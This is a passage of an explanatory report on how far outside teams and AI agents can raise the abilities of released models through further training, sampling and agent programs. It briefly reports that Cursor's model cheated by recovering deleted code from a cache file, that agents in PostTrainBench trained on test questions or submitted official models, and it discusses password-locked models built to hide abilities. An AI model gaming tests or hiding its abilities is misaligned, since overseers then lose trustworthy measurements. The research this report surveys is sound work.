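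Several later papers try to reconcile these findings. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training can both narrow and widen the range of problems a model solves, depending on the stage of training. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed models' answers but left their internal representation of arithmetic errors much the same.

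For mathematics and programming, the evidence suggests that experiments of this size mainly make existing abilities more reliable. Companies' training runs are much larger and may do more. Training can also raise a model's pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts, above its starting level. Yue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on worked solutions from a stronger model raised this score for every number of attempts, so good examples can help a model solve problems that it would not solve through repeated attempts alone.

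### Buying attempts instead of training

If an actor can check answers automatically, it can make up for much of its lack of training skill with computation. It generates many answers, runs the checker and keeps one that passes. The number of attempts needed to succeed with probability q is

$$k = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, it needs 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of solving it at least once. It needs about 3,000 attempts if the success rate is 0.1%, and about 3 million if the rate is one in a million.

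Generating 100 answers per problem takes less computation than training if the actor has few problems. The expert iteration described above generated 32,000 attempts, enough to try 320 problems 100 times each. An actor with ten problems would therefore save computation by skipping the training, and would save staff time too. A company that answers millions of questions a day would waste a great deal of money by generating 100 answers to each. A developer's better training may therefore give it a large commercial advantage but little protection against someone who needs only one success.

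The checker has to be reliable. Tests can check a program, and proof software can check a formal proof. Suppose instead that a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 2% of the time, then only

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 29\%$$

of the accepted answers are correct, and generating more answers doesn't improve that share. Taking the most common answer is no substitute when the right one is rare, because a single popular mistake will outvote it. Yue and colleagues accordingly use pass@k to measure what a model could do, and warn that practical ways of choosing an answer may miss successes that it counts.

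Trying out a business strategy or an untested chemical recipe may be the only reliable way to check it. Each attempt then takes days or weeks and uses up materials, and some failures are dangerous. In such fields, an actor needs a model that is usually right the first time or a specialist who can spot the good answer. The developer's training and the specialist's knowledge therefore matter more there than in programming.

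### Abilities that nobody hid on purpose

A weakness of all the password experiments is that the experimenters added the lock themselves, usually with a short round of fine-tuning. More fine-tuning may remove such a lock more easily than it would bring out an ability that was hard to reach from the start. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models of 18 million weights that learned the task and the lock together from the beginning. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that had acquired the lock later. The number of examples was still small, but the task, applying a series of simple functions to four digits, was artificial.

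The locked models had other features that made recovery easier. Most had first received extra training to do the task very well, so their ability may have been easier to bring out than a hidden ability that arose naturally. Their poor answers also imitated a weaker model's genuine attempts at the task, which gave reinforcement learning something to reward, whereas a real model might never show its hidden ability by chance.

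OpenAI's chat model gpt-3.5-turbo often suggested illegal chess moves. The share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25% across prompts that almost always produced something in the form of a chess move. In 2024 an experimenter fine-tuned the model on good moves, using several prompt formats. Some prompts gave the game so far as a single block of standard notation, and others split the same moves across alternating chat messages. Fine-tuning largely removed the differences between prompts that differed only in wording. But the models that saw the game as separate messages still made clearly more illegal moves than those that saw it as a block, even though they were trained on the same moves.

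A tester who happened to choose the chat format would have fine-tuned the model, seen its score level off and underestimated the model. Many outsiders trying different formats would probably have found the better one. A longer fine-tuning run might still have closed the gap between the formats. The model had probably seen a lot of chess in standard notation, so format may matter less for other tasks. A related OpenAI model that simply continues text, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, made illegal moves at most 0.25% of the time, and none of the fine-tuned chat models matched it. But it has different weights, so its score doesn't prove that the chat model could have done as well.

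Better prompting also recovered a good deal of chess ability from a later chat model, GPT-4o. Willison (2024) describes how the blogger Dynomight got it to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two tricks that helped most were including three examples of positions with valid moves and having the model repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one. Both are easy to apply once someone has thought of them.

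Researchers know of few natural cases of hidden capabilities, so they build artificial ones. The results are good evidence that an actor with the model's weights and a handful of good examples can recover many hidden abilities with little effort. They are much weaker evidence about abilities that exceed those of any available expert, because nobody could write the examples and perhaps nobody could check the answers.

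## Comparisons of organisations that trained the same base model further

In the password experiments, the same team hid the ability and looked for it. Open-weight models allow a more realistic test, because two organisations can train the same base model separately and compare the results. Few such comparisons exist, since most companies keep the base versions of their strongest models private, but they are the most direct evidence of how much a company's undisclosed training methods improve a model's capabilities.

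### Two teams and one base model

Qwen2.5-32B is an open-weight base model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, trained it by reinforcement learning as part of its work on the reasoning model R1, published in January 2025. DeepSeek's version scored 47% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition with 30 questions. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried to match this score with the same base model. Their first attempt used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek had published, and scored 30%.

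The 17-point difference is about five questions out of 30. Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details, because several other groups had also struggled to reproduce its results. They found four changes that raised their own model's score to 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

GRPO has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts with one another. A correct answer earns a reward R of 1 and a wrong one −1. Each attempt i then gets an advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

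$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the words in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the words in the others less probable. The final version of the algorithm maximises the average, over many questions, of

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\min\Big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_1,\,1+\varepsilon_2)\,A_i\Big)$$

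and uses only questions for which the group contains at least one correct and one wrong attempt. The sums run over every token t (a word or piece of a word) in every attempt i, and N is the total number of tokens in the group. The ratio r is a token's new probability divided by its probability at the start of the round. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearest limit, so training gains nothing by pushing a probability further in one round. Standard GRPO also penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point. Yu and colleagues dropped that penalty because a model that learns to reason at length has to move a long way from where it started.

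One of the four changes was to raise the upper limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28 while leaving the lower limit at 0.2. With both limits at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only 1.2% in a round, while a token at 90% has no effective limit. Unusual ideas therefore became more likely only slowly, and the model's attempts were soon nearly identical. With the higher limit, a token that rises as far as allowed in every round goes from 1% to 50% in 16 rounds instead of 22.

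The team also used what it calls dynamic sampling, in which the program discards any group of 16 attempts at a question that are all correct or all wrong, and keeps drawing questions until the batch is full. In such a group, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from it. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time produces 16 correct attempts in 44% of cases, and all-correct groups become more common as the model improves.

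The remaining two changes concern long answers. Standard GRPO gives each attempt the same total weight, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. The model was slow to learn from good long reasoning, and training barely discouraged long stretches of gibberish. The new objective counts every token equally. The team also changed how it treated answers that hit the length limit, which it had at first punished even when the reasoning was sound. It tried ignoring these answers, and later gave a gradual penalty to answers longer than 16,384 tokens:

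$$R_{\text{length}} = -\frac{|y| - 16{,}384}{4{,}096}$$

where |y| is the length of the answer. The penalty reaches −1 at 20,480 tokens, where the program cuts the answer off. An answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

The team reported the score on AIME 2024 after each addition, averaged over 32 runs of the test.

| Version | Score (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 30 | |
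| Ignoring answers that hit the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Raising the upper limit on probability changes | 38 | 2 |
| Gradual length penalty | 41 | 3 |
| Counting every token equally | 42 | 1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 |

The gains depend on the order in which Yu and colleagues added the changes. Dynamic sampling added 8 points, but it might have added fewer if they had introduced it first, when there were few questions the model got right on every attempt. Counting every token equally added only a point, but they kept it because it made training more stable. They also tracked the AIME score during training, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the recipe to this test. Their three-point lead over DeepSeek is about one question on a 30-question test, so they caught up with DeepSeek but may not have overtaken it.

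The missing knowledge seems to have been mostly about method. The team didn't have DeepSeek's training problems, but got from 30% to 50% by changing the algorithm. It collected its own 17,000 problems from the web and competition sites, which required no secret information, and had a language model rewrite them so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check easily. For instance, a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6 was rewritten so that the answer was 11 + 2 + 6 = 19. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it used the same four techniques, but an outsider only needs a recipe that works as well.

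The ByteDance team published its result about two months after DeepSeek. That is fast, but ByteDance is a large AI company with plenty of computers and experienced staff. The team then published its code and problems, so a less experienced team could start from a score of 50%. L, the time outsiders need to reach the developer's score, was therefore about two months for the first outsider and could be much shorter for later ones.

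### What OpenAI and METR each added to GPT-4

An older study measured how much post-training a company did on its own model and how much outsiders could then add. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published it in March 2024. OpenAI gave METR access to the base version of GPT-4, which it has never offered to the public. METR compared this with the versions that OpenAI released in March and June 2023. It left out the later GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base.

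The test had 195 tasks in 12 groups, such as repairing a misconfigured server, copying a simple web game, answering science questions and estimating unknown quantities. With the same simple agent program, the base model completed 5% of the tasks and the June version completed 30%. OpenAI's post-training raised the score by about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's best agent program.

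METR then tried to improve on the June version. It added tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning, and rewrote the prompts. It also collected 8,947 human ratings of possible actions and used them to train a second model, which chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Together, these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%. Each score has a margin of error of 6 points, so if the results were independent, the 8-point difference would have a margin of about 8.5 points. METR therefore calls the gain not statistically significant.

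Two popular agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain software library, did noticeably worse than METR's simple agent program when using the same model. An outsider who picks ready-made software can therefore get less out of a model than its developer did. The next section covers later, better-controlled tests.

The 25 points from OpenAI are an imprecise measure of its advantage, because METR spent only a day or two writing prompts for the base model, and more effort would probably have raised the 5%. METR also excluded some groups of tasks on which a GPT-4 Turbo agent never succeeded, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, which offered supervised training but not reinforcement learning. With the weights, it might have gained more than 8 points. The tasks did not mainly test dangerous abilities,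 and OpenAI may have left more room for improvement in areas it had no commercial reason to work on.

Post-training changes a model's weights, so a person who stole the June version would also have got the 25 points that OpenAI's post-training added. The developer's lead in post-training matters more when outsiders have only the base model. METR's result suggests that a modest effort didn't add much to a model that its developer had already trained well for such tasks. But these models are from 2023, and in the more recent cases below, outsiders added a great deal.

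### An outsider that overtook the developer

Z.ai, a Chinese company, published GLM-4.5-Air and its base model in July 2025. The American company Prime Intellect trained the base model further, without Z.ai's post-training. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting model in *INTELLECT-3* and compare it with Z.ai's own version. They ran all the tests themselves, with the same settings for both models, and accessed models through their makers' own services where possible so that poor hosting wouldn't lower a competitor's score.

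| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 90.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.0 | 82.0 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.3 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 74.4 | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.6 | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 75.3 |

Within about five months of Z.ai's release, Prime Intellect had a model that scored higher than Z.ai's on all six tests. The differences were only about a point on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which could easily be chance, but 6 to 8 points on the mathematics and programming tests.

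Prime Intellect used publicly known methods. It first fine-tuned the model on about 220 billion tokens of public examples, then used reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, web research and software repair, most of them also from public sources. The work took two months on 512 H200 chips, including trial runs, or at most about 740,000 chip-hours. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, put the rent for an H100, a slightly older chip, at $2.50 to $3 an hour. At that price the computation would have cost around $2 million, which many companies and most governments could afford. Z.ai hasn't published comparable figures for its own post-training, so it isn't publicly known whether Prime Intellect spent more.

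DeepSeek contributed indirectly to this result, because much of the fine-tuning data consists of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The training was therefore partly distillation, and the last column of the table gives some idea of how much this can explain. INTELLECT-3 beat DeepSeek-R1 by 7 to 15 points in mathematics and programming, so it did more than copy DeepSeek-R1 there. It scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the science and expert questions.

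Z.ai could presumably have caught up with INTELLECT-3 by training GLM-4.5-Air for longer, since Senghaas and colleagues report that INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when they stopped training it. By then Z.ai had moved on to GLM-4.6, a model more than three times as large, which scored higher than INTELLECT-3 on five of the six tests.

### Cursor and Moonshot

Cursor sells a program for writing software with AI. Its model Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, dates the release of K2.5 to 27 January 2026. Cursor published its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) in March.

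Cursor made Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further, first on a large body of text that was mostly code and then with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. It ran these tasks in the same agent program that its customers use. On CursorBench, a private test that Cursor made from its own engineers' work, Composer 2 scored 61.3% and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%. CursorBench tasks have short, vague instructions and require a median of 181 lines of changes. Tasks in similar public tests typically require 7 to 10 lines and have much fuller instructions.

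The gap was much smaller on public tests, and its size depended on who had tested Kimi K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real faults in software projects, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Cursor measured 65.1% for Kimi K2.5 in its own agent program, but Moonshot had reported 73.0%, so the gap is either 8.6 points or 0.7 points. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Composer 2 scored 61.7%, while K2.5 scored 47.3% by Cursor's measurement and 50.8% by Moonshot's. Cursor had trained Composer 2, but not K2.5, to work in its agent program, so Moonshot's figures give the fairer comparison.

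The large gap on CursorBench probably came from data and knowledge of the task more than from a secret algorithm. Cursor describes its training method in some detail, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the additional training data as undisclosed. Millions of people's everyday requests to a coding tool are hard to buy or imitate. But Cursor designed the test, and nobody outside the company can check whether the test favours the habits Cursor trained into its model.

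Composer 2 is also relevant to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds ability. Cursor reports that training raised both the model's average score and the share of tasks it solved at least once in several attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in smaller experiments. The difference may be because Cursor's run was far larger and covered long, multi-step tasks, but the company reports no test with hundreds of attempts at each task.

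Moonshot released its next version, Kimi K2.6, on 20 April. On 18 May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which it had trained from the same K2.5 weights as Composer 2. The table gives the scores each company published for its own model. The K2.6 scores come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, and the Composer 2.5 scores come from handyai in the newsletter *Model Drop*.

| Release in 2026 | Model | Terminal-Bench (%) | SWE-bench Multilingual (%) |
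|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 50.8 | 73.0 |
| March | Composer 2 (Cursor) | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 66.7 | 76.7 |
| 18 May | Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 69.3 | 79.8 |

On these tests each company led for only about a month before the other passed it. The companies used different agent programs, so the smaller differences in score mean little. K2.6 has the same design as K2.5, but Moonshot may have started it from different weights, in which case part of its gain comes from a better starting point. It is unknown how long Cursor led on CursorBench, its private test, because neither of its reports on Composer includes a score for K2.6.

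*Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026), by the outside firm Artificial Analysis, compares two Cursor models that certainly share a starting point. Composer 2 scored 48 on the firm's index of coding agents, and Composer 2.5 scored 62. The index appears to be the average of three tests, and almost all of the gain came from one of them, a hard set of software faults on which the score rose from 12% to 47%. On Terminal-Bench, the firm measured a rise from 64% to 66%, while Cursor reported a rise from 61.7% to 69.3%.

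Cursor got 14 more points from the same Kimi K2.5 weights in about two months. A tester who took Composer 2's March score as the best Kimi K2.5 could do would have badly underestimated it. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor attributes the gain to harder training tasks, 25 times as many computer-generated tasks, and a way of showing the model at which step it went wrong. To generate a task, Cursor has an agent delete a feature from a working program, and the model must then rebuild it until the original tests pass. The model sometimes cheated, once by recovering a deleted part of a program from a leftover cache file, and Cursor needed monitoring software to catch this.

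This progress may have taken a lot of computation. According to Artificial Analysis, Cursor attributes about 85% of the total computation behind Composer 2.5 to its own additional training. If the total includes Moonshot's work, Cursor used between five and six times as much computation as Moonshot had on Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* describes the figure as a share of the computing budget, which could also mean Cursor's own budget. On the first reading, the further training used far more computation than the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, which typically used less than 1% of the original computation. It would also be harder to describe as eliciting what the weights already hold, since a company could train a new model with that much computation. Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch.

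### How recipes spread

Other companies soon used the ByteDance team's work in their own training. Prime Intellect took some of its mathematics problems from the ByteDance collection. It also discarded groups of attempts that were all correct or all wrong, as in dynamic sampling. The argument for equality predicts this convergence, in which each published recipe becomes the next team's starting point.

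A training technique that helps one team may not help another. Ignoring answers that hit the length limit added 6 points in the ByteDance experiment. Cursor tried the same technique at small scale, saw no benefit and left it out. Its model summarises its own work when it runs out of space, so it seldom hits the limit. A team in Cursor's position that copied the published recipe exactly would have kept a step it didn't need. Cursor avoided this because it had the expertise to test the technique and interpret the result.

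Prime Intellect and Cursor also separately had the same problem with large-scale reinforcement learning, which uses one program to generate attempts and another to adjust the weights. The two programs can calculate slightly different probabilities from identical weights. At Prime Intellect, Senghaas and colleagues found that this could crash a run several days in, and solved it by ignoring tokens on which the programs disagreed too much. Cursor recorded which parts of the model were active during each attempt and forced the training program to use the same parts. It also found that a faster, less exact method of division made training fail after roughly a hundred steps in one number format but did no harm in another.

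Details like these resemble the length of the wire in Collins's laser, because a team that doesn't know about them can lose weeks without understanding why. Unlike the laser builders, both companies wrote the details down, and Prime Intellect also published its code. Yu and colleagues warn that small changes in data or settings can still lead to very different results, and that even well-founded expectations often turn out wrong. To spot trouble early, they watch the length of answers, the rewards and the variety of the model's attempts during a run, which takes judgement that published code doesn't fully replace.

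### AI agents as the outsiders

All the outsiders so far were companies with expert staff. Rank and colleagues tested AI agents, a much weaker kind of outsider. They gave the agents a small base model, one H100 chip for 10 hours and internet access, and asked them to train the model for a particular test. The agents got no starting code, data or advice. Rank and colleagues used four base models and seven tests, and compared the agents' versions with the official versions from the companies that made the base models.

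The official versions averaged 51.1%, and the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% without worked examples in the prompt and 18.1% with a few. Much of the agents' improvement may therefore have come from teaching the base models to answer in the right format. An official version typically takes thousands of chip-hours to train, so money and time probably explain a good part of the remaining difference.

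The agents sometimes beat the official versions when they could concentrate on one skill. One of them trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's official version, which Google had trained to do many other things too, scored 67%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading the official version and submitting it. Rank and colleagues gave these runs the base model's score when they detected them. A real outsider would be free to download the official version, and that would usually be the sensible choice.

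The gap has been shrinking quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, scored 17.1%. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), GPT-5.5 reached 27.8%. An open-weight model with only 35 billion parameters reached 30.0% after its makers trained it on records of other post-training work. Some of the skill of post-training can therefore be stored in a model's weights, which others can copy.

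*TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. The untrained model averaged 4.5%, the version from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 36.5%, and Alibaba's official version 44.8%. The agent thus achieved about 79% of the official improvement. These figures aren't directly comparable with the averages over four models. The differences between the tests are also instructive:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol's version | Official version |
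|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| Health advice | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| School-level word problems | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Writing short programs | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Creative writing | 13.6 | 49.2 |

By far the largest gap is in creative writing, where a program can't check whether an answer is right. Companies pay people to judge such answers, which an agent with ten hours and one chip can't do. This fits the earlier finding that outsiders do best where answers are easy to check. However, this is only one test, and another language model judged the answers.

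### What these comparisons cannot separate

Two organisations that train the same base model usually differ in method, data, computation and staff. Separating the effects of even two of these would require swapping them one at a time. In a hypothetical case, an outsider scores 30 and the developer 47. The outsider would score 36 with the developer's method and its own data, and 34 with the developer's data and its own method. Method then accounts for 6 of the 17 points if the outsider adopts it first, but 13 if it adopts the data first. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the method works better with the developer's data. The ByteDance team came closest to such an experiment, but it could vary only its own setup.

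Timing also affects these comparisons, because an outsider usually starts after the developer has finished, when better public methods and data are available. Prime Intellect's lead over Z.ai may partly reflect five months of progress across the field. A developer also has to make a model that is safe, pleasant to use and competent in many languages, while an outsider can train for a few chosen tests. A higher score on those tests doesn't show that the outsider's model would do better on a task that neither organisation had prepared for.

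The published cases probably overrepresent successes, because a team that trains a base model for months and falls short of the official version has little reason to announce it. The cases also involve models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, which all publish their weights and a fair amount about their methods. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less about how they train their leading models, and no outsider has had the base weights of those models to train. If their methods are further ahead of public knowledge than DeepSeek's were in January 2025, an outsider could need much longer than two months to catch up.

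## Controlled comparisons of agent programs around one model

Cursor and Moonshot reported different scores for Kimi K2.5, probably in part because they ran it in different agent programs. People who only rent access to a model can also choose their agent program, so two customers of one service could get different results, just as two holders of the same weights could. Several studies from late 2025 and 2026 measured the effect of the agent program by running one model on the same tasks in different programs.

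### How an agent program works

An agent program turns a model's text into actions. It first sends the model standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the task. The model replies with an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which chooses its next action. This continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens. Researchers call this loop ReAct. It takes very little code. For example, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, is about 100 lines long, according to Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*.

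More elaborate programs add planning. Some have the model write a plan, then give the plan to the model in a fresh conversation to carry out. Before each action in METR's program Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several copies each propose an action, and other copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

In theory, having a rater choose among several proposed actions at each step could help a great deal on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 correct actions in a row and the model chooses correctly 90% of the time. It finishes 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of such tasks. With three independent proposals at each step and a rater that always recognises a correct one, the chance of a correct action rises to 99.9%, and the model finishes 98% of the tasks. The real benefit is smaller, because raters make mistakes, the proposals tend to share the same errors,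 and a model working alone can often correct a wrong step.

The program also manages the model's memory. The model retains nothing between calls, so the program has to resend any earlier text the model needs. Only a limited amount of text can fit in each call, and this limit is called the context window. When the conversation gets too long, some programs drop the oldest messages. Claude Code (made by Anthropic) and OpenCode (an open-source program) replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. mini-SWE-agent does neither, so its run ends when the window is full.

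Sending the conversation again at every step makes long runs expensive. If the instructions and tool descriptions take up P tokens and each step adds a tokens, then n steps without compaction use

$$nP + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens of input. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured P as 16,600 tokens for Claude Code, 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with one of their models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on hard programming tasks and Claude Code took 104. If every step added 500 tokens, mini-SWE-agent would use 5.0 million tokens and Claude Code 4.4 million. Liu and Han did find that the program with the shortest instructions used the most tokens with this model.

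These design choices also affect one another. For example, *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, notes that good search tools matter less when the user directs the work by pointing the program to the right files, because the model doesn't have to find them.

### Programming tasks

Anthropic optimises its agent program, Claude Code, for its own models, and OpenAI does the same with Codex. In February 2026, METR tested whether this gives Claude Code and Codex an advantage over its own general-purpose programs, ReAct and Triframe. It compared time horizons, meaning the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. Preliminary results suggested that ReAct was the better of METR's two programs for Opus 4.5, and Triframe for GPT-5.

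METR compared the results by bootstrapping. This means drawing many random samples from the real results, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed, then recalculating both time horizons for each sample to see which is longer. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the results lean towards Triframe. Neither difference was statistically significant, which by the usual standard would require one program to win more than 97.5% of the samples.

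A result near 50% doesn't show that two programs are equally good, since a very imprecise measurement could also produce that result. METR concluded only that the specialised programs don't make a huge difference. It let Opus 4.5 use up to 8 million tokens, and repeating the test in Claude Code with a limit of 32 million hardly changed the time horizon. But METR's adapted versions of Claude Code and Codex still had some flaws, and a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for coding might have done better in Codex.

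Behaviour that suits interactive use can be a handicap when an agent works without a user. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, but METR's tasks had no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work, although nobody was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

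*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, compared three open-source agent programs on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the other two. The largest difference, 8 percentage points, amounts to four tasks and has a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points.

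Reported token use differed far more. Vats and Golev divided all the tokens a program used, including those used on failed tasks, by the number of tasks it solved. For Qwen, this gave about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, a factor of about 41. For MiniMax, the factor was 42. The programs took similar numbers of turns, so the difference must lie in the tokens used, or counted, per turn.

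Part of this factor probably comes from differences in how the programs count tokens. Goose's total is about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. Even mini-SWE-agent's instructions are longer than 750 tokens, and a program that resends the conversation at every turn should use many times that. Vats and Golev acknowledge that Goose reports its tokens differently, but consider the ratio sound because it is based on totals. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK report tokens in the same way as each other, and OpenCode used only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many per solved task as OpenHands-SDK.

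Neither study shows how much a score would change if the same program ran again. Liu and Han did repeat some runs. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software faults. They ran all seven on the 45 hardest tasks and four of them on a larger set of 445 as well. The table gives the percentage solved on the larger set, with two figures where Liu and Han ran the same model and program twice.

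| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6 | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 |

Averaged over the four models, the scores for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic makes along with Claude Code, scored only about 2 points higher with Claude Code than with mini-SWE-agent, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching programs changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same program, while switching models changed 26%.

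These figures show how easily chance can produce a difference in score. If D of n tasks change outcome between two runs, and each change is equally likely to go in either direction, the standard error of the difference in score is √D/n. When 13% of outcomes change, that is about 5.4 points on 45 tasks and 1.7 points on 445. The 8-point difference between Goose and OpenCode on 50 tasks is therefore well within what a rerun might produce. Misleading differences can occur even in large tests. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three programs were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode. If Liu and Han had reported only the second run, that difference would have looked significant.

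The clearest real effect was OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. The model's replies sometimes hit a length limit. Claude Code then asked the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. On the affected tasks, raising OpenCode's limit increased its successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase fits this explanation but is not quite statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but by less than 2 on the larger set. A user can't assume that the best program for one model will be the best for another.

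Cost also depended on the combination of model and agent program. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode and succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts, compared with 36 for OpenCode. An actor who can check answers automatically might do better to use OpenCode and spend the savings on two or three more attempts at each task.

### General questions and scientific code

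The differences between agent programs have been much larger on other kinds of task. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three programs: ReAct, a planner followed by an executor, and a combination of planner, actor and rater. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that can require searching the web, reading files and running code. Each model had three attempts at 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2).

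The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst program. A software fault stopped some attempts with Anthropic's models, and two columns exclude those attempts.

| Model | Level 1, without faulty attempts | Level 2, faults counted as failures | Level 2, without faulty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
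| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 had the largest gap, answering 84% of the harder questions correctly with the planner-actor-rater program but only 56% with ReAct. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the program. Among Anthropic's models, this was true on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the strongest model had the widest gap. The planner-actor-rater program clearly outperformed ReAct on the harder questions for Anthropic's models, but for Gemini and GPT-5.5 the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

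The true effect for Opus 4.7 could be well below 28 points. The fault arose when Anthropic's page-fetching tool returned an error that the company's own software library couldn't read. It mostly affected the two planning programs, so counting those attempts as failures makes these programs look worse than they are. But questions that need hard-to-fetch pages may be harder than average, in which case leaving them out makes the programs look better. Choosing the best and worst of three programs also exaggerates the difference, since even identical programs would differ a little by chance.

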